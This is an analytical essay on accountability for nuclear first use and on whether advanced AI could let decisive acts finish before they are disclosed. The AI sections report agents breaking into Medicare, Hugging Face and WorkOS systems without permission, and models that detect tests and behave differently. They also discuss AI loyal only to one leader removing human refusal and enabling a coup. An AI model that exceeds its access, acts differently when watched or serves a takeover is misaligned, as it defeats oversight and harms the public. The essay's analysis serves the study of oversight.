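The lag is much longer when a president considers a strike and decides against it. Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor and the author of *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, told Harvard Magazine that the public learns of such episodes 30 or 40 years later. The magazine lists nine, in which Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to a nuclear catastrophe. By her count, the public didn't know about eight of them at the time. Nobody could therefore ask those presidents, while they were in office, how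 close they had come or what they would do next time. Scarry suggests requiring presidents to report in each year's State of the Union address how often they considered a nuclear option.

A second obstacle is that a nuclear strike needs only a few officers for a few minutes, so it would be over before citizens could refuse to take part. By contrast, a conventional war depends on soldiers, factory workers and taxpayers for months or years, and it becomes hard to fight if enough of them withdraw their support.

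A nuclear war could destroy the institutions that would investigate it. Van Buuren expects that using a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state would probably devastate the attacker too. The leaders and most of the voters might be dead. Any surviving institutions might be unable to establish who fired first or whether a false alarm set off the exchange. She considers other disasters more reversible. Several democracies whose citizens survived authoritarian occupation later recovered.

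Such destruction would shield the person responsible, like the acts in the earlier simple model that protect whoever commits them, so the threat of a later sanction would deter very little. A leader would also fear dying in the enemy's retaliation. This fear has probably done more than any election to prevent nuclear war, but that restraint comes from the enemy rather than from voters.

Van Buuren attributes some of these obstacles to strategies that governments have chosen, and others to the weapons themselves:

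| Obstacle | What it prevents | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | Other institutions and citizens having a say beforehand | Strategy: the wish to guarantee rapid retaliation |
| Leaders must sound willing to fire | Voters learning what candidates would really do | Strategy: the belief that threats need a stated intention |
| Long secrecy | Judging the decision on the evidence | Mostly strategy, though some technical secrets prevent the spread of weapons |
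| Speed and few participants | Withdrawing consent once a war has begun | The weapons |
| Destructive power | Elections, trials and inquiries afterwards | The weapons |
| Worldwide effects | A vote for everyone at risk | The weapons |

The distinction between strategic obstacles and those inherent in the weapons matters because governments could change the strategic ones without giving up their arsenals. The small number of participants does not fit neatly into either category. A government could design its weapons to require fifty people to release them, but it could not make their use depend on the cooperation of millions, as a long conventional war does. That limit seems to be inherent in the weapons.

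The last row concerns who counts as a citizen for this purpose. One common principle gives a say in a decision to everyone it affects, and another gives a say to everyone the state coerces. Van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons violate both principles, since a few states threaten people all over the world who cannot vote in their elections. Critics can object that these principles would also give foreigners a vote on interest rates or carbon emissions. But even a reader who rejects the principles may think that people who could be killed by a decision have a stronger claim to be heard than people whose mortgage payments would rise.

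### Scarry's constitutional argument

Scarry reaches a stronger conclusion than van Buuren, using a different argument. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, which Harvard Magazine discusses at length, she argues that nuclear arsenals violate the American Constitution and ought to be abolished. On her reading, the Constitution requires Congress to declare war, under Article I, and the population to fight it. Both requirements are meant to slow down the one kind of action that causes mass injury.

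Elaine Scarry argues that nuclear weapons remove two checks on going to war, a declaration by Congress and the consent of the people who would have to fight. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they allow a very small number of people to kill a very large number, so the population cannot take part in authorising the attack. She regards soldiers' consent as real even though armies punish disobedience. Some 250,000 Confederate soldiers deserted in the Civil War, and Churchill complained after the First World War that British soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. Scarry observes that Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of the atomic bomb, and she blames the bomb for much of Congress's decline. She wants Congress to impeach any president who goes to war without a declaration, and she would bring back the military draft.

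One reply draws on Green's view that the president is the best source of democratic legitimacy for nuclear decisions, because the whole country elects the president, whereas each legislator answers to a single state or district. He and Whitlark also point to existing safeguards, such as the role of military commanders and the 25th Amendment, which allows the vice-president and cabinet to remove a president unable to do the job. These safeguards are better suited to a president who is mentally unfit than to one who calmly makes a terrible decision.

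Scarry's historical claim is open to doubt as well. By her own list, the United States formally declared only five wars before 1945, and presidents often sent forces abroad without a declaration, including for long occupations of Haiti and Nicaragua. The wars in Korea and Vietnam were also undeclared, but they were fought with conventional weapons and large conscript armies, so it is hard to blame the bomb for all of Congress's weakness. Nor did conscription stop the Vietnam War from lasting for years after it became unpopular. These objections leave room for a more modest argument, that a nuclear strike gives the population no time to refuse, as a long war does even if people often fail to use it.

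The Constitution's history also supports a distinction between retaliation and first use. At the convention of 1787, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed giving Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it, so that presidents could still repel sudden attacks. That power to repel attacks could cover nuclear retaliation without covering a nuclear attack on a country that has not used such weapons, which would look like starting a new war.

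### First use against a country without nuclear weapons

Van Buuren limits her argument about destroyed institutions to attacks on states defended by nuclear weapons. If the United States dropped one bomb on a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, American courts, newspapers and elections would probably continue as before, as they did in 1945. Her argument about accountability afterwards is weakest in this case, which is also when accountability is most needed, because no enemy could retaliate in kind.

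Some standards for judging such an act already exist. In the same roundtable, Nina Tannenwald describes the assurances that the United States and four other nuclear powers first gave in 1978, and have renewed since, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She calls these a partial no-first-use regime. A president who broke this promise would have to explain why. But the American version does not protect states that are violating the treaty, which could give a president a ready excuse. Van Buuren counts this exception as one more form of nuclear coercion.

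American institutions would have several sanctions, none of them easy to use. Voters could remove a first-term president at the next election, but if the president was in a second term and could not stand again, they could punish only the party. The House could impeach, but the Senate needs a two-thirds majority to convict and has never convicted a president. Criminal prosecution became less likely in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* that former presidents have absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president who gave the order as commander-in-chief would have a strong claim to immunity. Van Buuren notes that courts have played little part in nuclear matters so far, and sees little prospect of an international prosecution.

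The voters judging the decision would not be the people it had harmed, as was also true after Hiroshima. This case therefore gives the most support to Van Buuren's point about who counts as a citizen, though it gives the least to her point about destroyed institutions.

### What surviving voters might do

Since the president would probably face no legal penalty, much would depend on public opinion. Polls show that approval of the Hiroshima bombing was high at first and had fallen a great deal by 1990, but most living Americans are too young to remember that war. Researchers have therefore turned to survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups of respondents slightly different versions of the same story. If the groups answer differently, the change in the story is the likely cause.

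In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans to test whether they treat nuclear weapons as taboo, and found only a weak aversion to using them. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Those who objected seemed to do so mainly because a strike might set a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This objection could fade if no such attack followed, so it offers only limited hope that anyone would be punished later.

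Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's 2017 study used a scenario modelled on Truman's choice. Iran attacks the United States, and a ground war follows. The United States can keep fighting and expect to win, losing 20,000 more soldiers, or it can drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A majority of respondents said they would approve of the bombing, even when it would kill two million civilians. More respondents said they would approve of the bombing than said they preferred it beforehand, which suggests that some people who would not have chosen a nuclear strike would support a president who had.

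*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario but varied the number of American lives at stake. In autumn 2024, its researchers asked 2,957 American adults to choose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, others that it would kill two million.

When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred the smaller strike and 14.8 per cent the larger one. When continuing the war would kill 40,000 Americans, these figures rose to 50 per cent and 35.9 per cent. Even to save 100 soldiers, more than 20 per cent preferred a nuclear strike. Still, about 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war. Support for first use therefore seems to depend heavily on how many American deaths it would prevent, and a president who used a nuclear weapon in a small war could not count on public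 support. The sample came from an online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so these percentages are better for comparing versions of the story than for estimating national opinion.

The same respondents later chose again with both strikes on offer. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and most of it went to the smaller one. One respondent hated thinking this way but found 100,000 deaths "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

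The second group is more relevant to accountability. After a real strike, a president might well say that the generals had proposed something far worse. The experiment suggests that this defense would persuade few people who had already considered and rejected the smaller strike. The first group's answers are more worrying for the decision itself, because an adviser could make a smaller strike look moderate by presenting an enormous one first.

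Opinion also divided along party lines. Among respondents who considered the smaller strike, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats preferred it to the ground war. The gap nearly disappeared among people with equally punitive attitudes on matters such as the death penalty, but most highly punitive respondents were Republicans. With opinion this divided, the Senate seems unlikely to reach the two-thirds vote needed to convict a president who could plausibly claim to have saved tens of thousands of soldiers.

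### What a survey experiment cannot show

Respondents in these experiments spend a few minutes on an invented news story. They see no photographs of burned children, hear no speeches from the opposition, and need not wonder whether another country will now use its own bomb. Public reaction to a real strike could therefore be much harsher, or it could be much milder because people often rally round a president in wartime. The experience of 1945 gives some support to the milder outcome, but the United States then had a monopoly on the bomb and was ending a world war.

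People also may not act on the approval or disapproval they express. A voter may think a strike was wrong and still vote for the president's party because of taxes or abortion. None of these experiments measures whether a candidate would lose an election.

The stories also remove most of the uncertainty. In the Iran scenario, respondents learn how many Americans would die in the ground war, how many Iranians the bomb would kill, and that the bomb would hasten the end of the war. No president could know these things. Respondents could accept the figure of 40,000 soldiers because the researchers had invented it as a premise of the scenario. After a real strike, such estimates would come from the administration that had ordered it, and the documents needed to check them might stay classified for decades.

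## Would advanced AI make decisive acts possible before they are disclosed?

An AI system's actions can go unnoticed for much longer than a nuclear strike, which the public would learn of within hours. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, got into non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI, the American company running the agent, took up to eight weeks to find out, and it told the Australian government only on 10 September. Nobody has found evidence that the intrusion harmed any individual. If a far more capable system did something irreversible in such an interval, the people entitled to object would learn of it too late to prevent it.

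Whether advanced AI could make a decisive act possible before it is disclosed depends on how fast AI systems gain abilities, how long outsiders take to learn what the systems have done, and how long the act would take to complete. Researchers have rough measurements of the first two, but the third is still debated.

### How fast capability grows

The usual measure of growth in AI capability is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. The model itself may take much less time than the expert, or more.

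Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR arrives at the number. Researchers run each model about eight times on every task, time human experts on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *t* is the time an expert needs, the curve can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

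In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Several estimates from 2026 are about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent reliability. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI developer Anthropic wrote of "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. These estimates are not fully independent, because some of them reanalyse METR's data.

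METR measures its time horizon with software and research tasks, and it warns that AI abilities vary greatly between types of work. No comparable test covers winning over generals or running a supply line. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026.

Reliability also matters, because a failed attempt at a decisive act may expose whoever made it. Suppose *b* is 0.86, so that a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon. It would then reach 99 per cent only on tasks about 200 times shorter than its horizon. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, those are tasks that take an expert about five minutes. Its horizon would have to double between seven and eight more times before it could do a 16-hour task that reliably, which would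 take about two and a half years at four months per doubling. The value of *b* is illustrative, and fitted curves are unreliable at their extremes. Still, the 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to what a leader could safely rely on a model to do in a decisive act.

Growth might speed up if AI systems took over AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, so the figure does not measure unsupervised research. It is also not independent, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share cannot keep rising at this rate, because it grew at least 26-fold in six months and can grow less than fourfold from here before it reaches 100 per cent.

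### How long disclosure takes

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI systems entered or tampered with computers they had no permission to use. These incidents offer some evidence about the delay between an act and its disclosure.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed or noticed it | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three outside organisations | From April | Anthropic | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
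| A Google model during a test | May | Google | About 19 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the Australian government | 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| A researcher's AI tool and WorkOS | 25 October | An employee of WorkOS, the victim | 30 October | 5 days |

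Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. The Medicare dates come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), where Anthony Albanese described the intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic dates, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) described a fourth case that the company revealed in September. The WorkOS case shows that such incidents continued into the autumn and were not limited to the largest developers. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a security researcher came forward and admitted that his tool had caused it by accident.

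None of these acts was decisive or secret state policy. The companies did not order them and describe them as accidents of training and testing. These cases are evidence only about how long such acts take to become public.

The victims noticed within days, while the developers who reviewed their own records took months. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published a full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. For the first days, the public knew that somebody had attacked Hugging Face but not who, and a legislature could have done little with that information.

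The Medicare case can be divided up more finely, thanks to nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what they contain. Counting from 18 June:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
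- It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- Nine more days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office.
- Albanese told the public five days after that, on 24 September.

That makes 98 days in all. In Australian time, the agent got in on the morning of 19 June, so every total is a day shorter. The company had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real.

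If the act were deliberate, whoever ordered it would know about it at once, so there would be no equivalent of the weeks in which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. But the leader could prolong the delay between knowing and telling, which was 29 days at OpenAI, for as long as they could keep the secret. Nixon's officials kept the bombing of Cambodia officially hidden for more than four years, and they had to keep far more people quiet than a company running software would.

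A larger count suggests that disclosure lags of two or three months are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. It lists 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the first action to disclosure.

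The true median lag is probably longer. The ledger omits undisclosed incidents, and because the count stops at 30 October 2026, it could include a September incident only if it was disclosed within two months. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Any incident the review finds from that November will have a lag of nearly a year or more.

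Governments seem to have been as poorly informed as everyone else. When Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion, he did not know about dozens of other cases, some involving American government websites, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to investigate, and that every major laboratory has the same problem. No court has tested the claims. If they are even roughly right, a state with the legal power to demand documents still struggled to find out what had happened.

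Outsiders can sometimes discover incidents on their own. Transluce, an independent research group, traced three further episodes from May and June. However, Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) stresses that Transluce found no evidence of a successful break-in in any of them and tied only two directly to OpenAI's agents.

### What outsiders cannot see

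Both OpenAI incidents in the table came from internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation before or without public release. OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally.

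Once a company releases a model, customers, rivals and academics can test it and complain about what they find. Before release, outsiders may not know that the model exists. They cannot see how capable it is, how many copies are running, what tasks the company has given them or which safeguards it has switched off. METR's regular chart covers public models, so the strongest system in the world may well be missing from it. Cancelling a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but does not by itself prevent the developer from using the model. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* notes that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests.

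Suppose a company uses a new model privately for six months. With horizons doubling every four months, that is one and a half doublings, so its internal system could have nearly three times the horizon of anything outsiders can test. A government with its own secret programme could have a similar lead. OpenAI has begun to admit outside evaluators, though Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps the right to withhold some material from them.

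Even after a disclosure, overseers may lack the information they need. In Manifold's ledger, fewer than a quarter of disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that for the most capable systems even complete disclosure might not be enough. It compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on software that helps American judges sentence defendants to the voluntary promises of leading AI companies. The sentencing software is a simple statistical model, so a court could end its secrecy by ordering the firm to explain it. Some recent models, by contrast, can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even overseers who have a model's code and training records can't be sure what it would do elsewhere.

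If Rost is right, there is a further delay between receiving information and being sure enough of it to act. The evidence is suggestive at best. Rost assigned all the ratings alone, and voluntary promises would be a weak control over any technology, so the six cases cannot show that disclosure fails because of the models' capability.

### How many doublings fit into a lag

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a delay of *L* months. The table shows this growth for a lag like the Medicare one, a two-year inquiry and a four-year electoral term, first with the recent doubling time and then with the older one.

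| Delay | Doublings, at 4 months each | Growth in horizon | Doublings, at 7 months each | Growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month lag | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Two-year inquiry | 6 | 64 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Four-year term | 12 | 4,096 times | 6.9 | 116 times |

If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would be about 27 hours after three months and 1,024 hours, or half a working year, after two years. After four years it would be more than 65,000 hours, which is over thirty years of one expert's work. Nobody knows how to test a claim like that, and the four-year figure is better treated as a reason not to extend the trend so far than as a forecast.

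By this measure, the three-month lag looks fairly harmless, because investigators who learn in September what an agent did in June are studying a system less than one doubling behind the latest. The delay in responding is more serious. After Snowden's leak, Congress took two years to end the telephone records programme, which had barely changed in that time. Australia's government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If that law passed in June, a year after the Medicare intrusion, it would apply to systems with eight times the horizon of the one that prompted it. Elections are slower still, and even candidates who wanted to be frank could hardly tell voters how they would use systems twelve doublings away.

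But growth during a lag does not make any particular act irreversible. It matters because overseers infer what is possible from what they last saw. Suppose that AI systems fall short of some dangerous ability by a factor of *k*. They will acquire it after

D × log₂(k)

months. If *k* is 8 and *D* is 4, that is twelve months. Reports that appeared every quarter, each three months out of date, would give overseers several chances to notice the trend and respond. An inquiry that took two years would report a year too late, however thorough it was.

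The same calculation is somewhat reassuring if the dangerous ability is remote. If *k* is 1,000, about forty months remain, which is enough time for even a slow inquiry to finish and for a legislature to act on it. But *k* is unknown, because nobody, including METR, has measured how far today's systems are from one that could give its owner power over every rival. That distance may not depend mainly on the length of tasks.

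### Will the trend hold?

There are good reasons to doubt that growth will continue at this pace, or that it is accelerating. In its September 2026 system card, a type of safety document it publishes with new models, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress, even though it says Claude leads a quarter of its research. One explanation is that the work Claude has taken over was not what held the research back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much of it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps only until a slower part sets the pace.

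Anthropic has considered whether progress might stall because the curves flatten or because chips and energy run short, but it thinks this is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's value depends on continued progress, so it is not a disinterested judge. A forum post on METR's January update, also titled *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and that these gains would be harder to repeat once such training used a sizeable share of their computing budget. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

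Longer forecasts vary even more. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey counted AI as general only if it outperformed very good professionals in nearly every occupation that is not mainly physical. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A system could be decisive in one area, such as breaking into military networks, without outperforming professionals in every occupation.

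These doubts change the calculation less than one might expect. Anthropic's finding concerns acceleration, so it is consistent with the horizon continuing to double every four months. Even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would still quadruple during a two-year inquiry. Growth would have to nearly stop for the slowest institutions to catch up, though slower growth would give the quicker ones more time.

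### Physical work and the length of a decisive act

A stronger reason for doubt is that a decisive act takes much more than a capable model. Someone may still have to manufacture weapons, build data centres, move troops or persuade officials, and better software speeds up this work only to a limited extent.

Let *W* be the time that people alone would need for the planning, programming and other desk work behind an act, *s* the factor by which AI speeds that work up, and *F* the time that physical steps take regardless. If disclosure comes *L* months after work begins, the act is complete before anyone can object when

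F + W/s < L

Take an operation that would need 16 months of desk work and then four months of building and moving equipment. If AI made the desk work 64 times faster, the whole operation would shrink from 20 months to about 4.3. That is still longer than the 84 days (2.8 months) it took Australia's government to hear about the Medicare portal, so a disclosure on that timetable could come early enough to stop it. Now suppose that 19 of the 20 months were desk work and only one was physical. The operation would take about 1.3 months, and would be over long before anybody learned of it. Further increases in speed make almost no difference to either result, because *F* already dominates. (The factor *s* is a speed-up. A model with 64 times the horizon does not necessarily work 64 times faster.)

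Acts that take place entirely on computers have almost no *F*. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a little over two days. At WorkOS, the tool had finished its bulk download before an employee noticed the unusual load. Both victims discovered what was happening about as quickly as one could hope, but still too late to prevent it. If the target had been a rival's early-warning system, the same few days might have been enough for an irreversible act.

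Lasting dominance would presumably require more than an intrusion, and physical bottlenecks matter more here. Yet they do not guarantee an early warning. The Manhattan Project involved a huge amount of physical work, and the public still learned of it only after Hiroshima. In the notation above, *F* was about three years and *L* was slightly longer. Some of the physical work might also happen openly for other reasons. A state that already had large data centres and a fleet of drones would have completed much of *F* before it decided to use them decisively, and the remaining steps might be mostly software.

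AI might also shorten the interval between an order and its point of no return. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* observes that institutions usually assign responsibility at identifiable moments of decision, and that an agent may merge several of these into one continuous sequence. A person who sees only the result may have missed the chance to intervene. The essay proposes measuring oversight by its "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows as it uses more AI. If use grew a hundredfold and the elasticity were 0.5, oversight would grow only tenfold, and each decision would get a tenth of the attention it got before. An institution could raise its elasticity by paying for more reviewers or for good software to help them.

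Developers have already taken steps that should reduce *L*. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the company resumed training its most powerful models in October, with stronger safeguards and without internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company was monitoring most uses of its models and every internal use that involved tools. If these steps work, an accident like the one in June should become known within days.

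Such monitoring may not expose a deliberate act, because its alerts go to the company first. If the company's leaders, or a government directing them, had ordered the act, they would learn nothing new from the alerts. Disclosure would then depend on an employee who saw the alerts and was willing to report them outside the company, and a project that relied on AI might employ fewer such people.

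## Would advanced AI reduce the number of people able to leak or refuse?

Congress learned how officers had hidden the bombing of Cambodia because Hal Knight, who had helped falsify the flight records, testified about it. Accountability after the fact depends on witnesses like him. If software had filed the false reports, Knight would have had nothing to tell the Senate. People who refuse an order can do even more than witnesses, because they may stop an act before it happens, while a leak often comes afterwards. A leader who could hand most of an operation to AI systems would need to trust or persuade far fewer people.

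### How leaks depend on the number of insiders

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, and Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to work out how much harder. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, are implausible because too many people would have had to keep quiet. In his model, each person who knows the secret has a small yearly chance *p* of revealing it, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak exposes it. If *N* people know, the chance of exposure within *t* years is roughly

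1 − exp(−N × p × t)

Grimes's exact formula uses 1 − (1 − p)^N instead of N × p. This is the chance that at least one of the *N* people leaks in a given year, and it is close to N × p when N × p is small.

He estimated *p* from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM programme of internet surveillance; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM he used the NSA's whole staff of 30,000 and six years, which gives a *p* of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million insiders. Tuskegee gave nearly the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 staff over six years, gave 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

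The table shows the exact formula's results for projects with 5,000 and 50 insiders, at his lowest and highest values of *p*.

| People who know | Yearly chance of a leak per person | Exposure within three months | Within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% | 51% | 99.9% |
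| 50 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11% |

With the lower value, a secret has an even chance of coming out within 34 years if 5,000 people know it, and within about 3,400 years if 50 people do.

Leaks were a weak safeguard against quick acts long before AI. Even with 5,000 insiders, the chance of exposure within three months is at most 16 per cent. In the rough formula, the chance of exposure depends on N × t, the number of insiders multiplied by the time they know the secret, and AI could reduce both. If it cut the number of insiders from 5,000 to 50 and preparation time from two years to two months, the total would fall from 10,000 person-years to about eight.

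Grimes's *Correction* (2016), which appeared five weeks after the paper, repaired an error that matters when the number of insiders changes. In the original, the total chance of exposure could fall as insiders died, although a secret that is out cannot become secret again. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time:

1 − exp(−∫ [1 − (1 − p)^N(t)] dt)

For a single event whose insiders were 40 years old on average and gradually die, Grimes now finds that the chance of exposure within ten years exceeds 5 per cent with about 1,328 insiders. The original figure was about 650, without the ten-year limit. The correction does not change the value of *p* or the results for a constant number of insiders, including those in the table. Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

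If an organisation replaced its staff with AI, *N* would change over time, but the dismissed staff would still count as insiders for anything they already knew, and they might be angrier than before. Grimes expected that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity, and so raise *p*. Automation therefore protects a plan mainly if the leader forms it after the staff have gone.

### How far to trust the model

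One commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values in the model "completely unsupportable". *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) explains why they are weak. Grimes used three cases, all of which became public, and nobody can count the secrets that never did. If most secrets survive, his *p* is too high. But he also counted everyone in each institution instead of only the people who knew, which makes *p* too low. If only 3,000 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the true *p* in that case would be about ten times his estimate. Grimes concedes that the choice of cases may have biased the result, though he thinks *p* is usually higher than his lowest figure.

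The Manhattan Project shows how much the estimated chance of exposure depends on who counts as an insider. With 120,000 workers, three years and the lower *p*, the exact formula gives a 69 per cent chance. But the public learned nothing of the bomb before Hiroshima, probably in large part because so few workers knew what they were making.

The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations. The comparison between 5,000 insiders and 50 is more robust, because it depends on *p* being the same for both groups but not on its exact value. That assumption may overstate how likely each of the 50 is to talk, because a leader who needs so few people can choose them for their loyalty.

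Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst exposed other people's bad science at the FBI laboratory after his superiors ignored hundreds of his letters. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press when managers did not take his worries seriously. Snowden was a contractor who came across the surveillance. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions, so Grimes could still call them insiders. Automation would therefore have a larger effect than it first appears, because a department full of AI systems would lack uninvolved colleagues as well as reluctant participants.

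The model's assumption that one leak is enough is also doubtful. Hagen gives examples of confessions and leaks that never convinced the authorities or the press, and the 1969 newspaper report on Cambodia did not stop the bombing. The philosopher David Coady points out that many plots need only temporary secrecy to succeed. The chance of exposure is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of an exposure that has any effect. The number of witnesses also influences whether exposure has an effect, because investigators are more likely to believe five people than one.

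### Three ways to remove a human check

The most detailed account of how AI could reduce a leader's dependence on other people is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They assume AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and to do physical work through robots. They acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist, but note that many researchers and industry leaders find them plausible within five or ten years. The report's argument depends on such systems being built, and its scenarios are invented.

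One worry is that a leader could have AI staff loyal only to him or her. Even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced them all, nobody would be left to refuse. Suppose carrying out an unlawful order takes a hundred people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.6 per cent. If it takes only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent.

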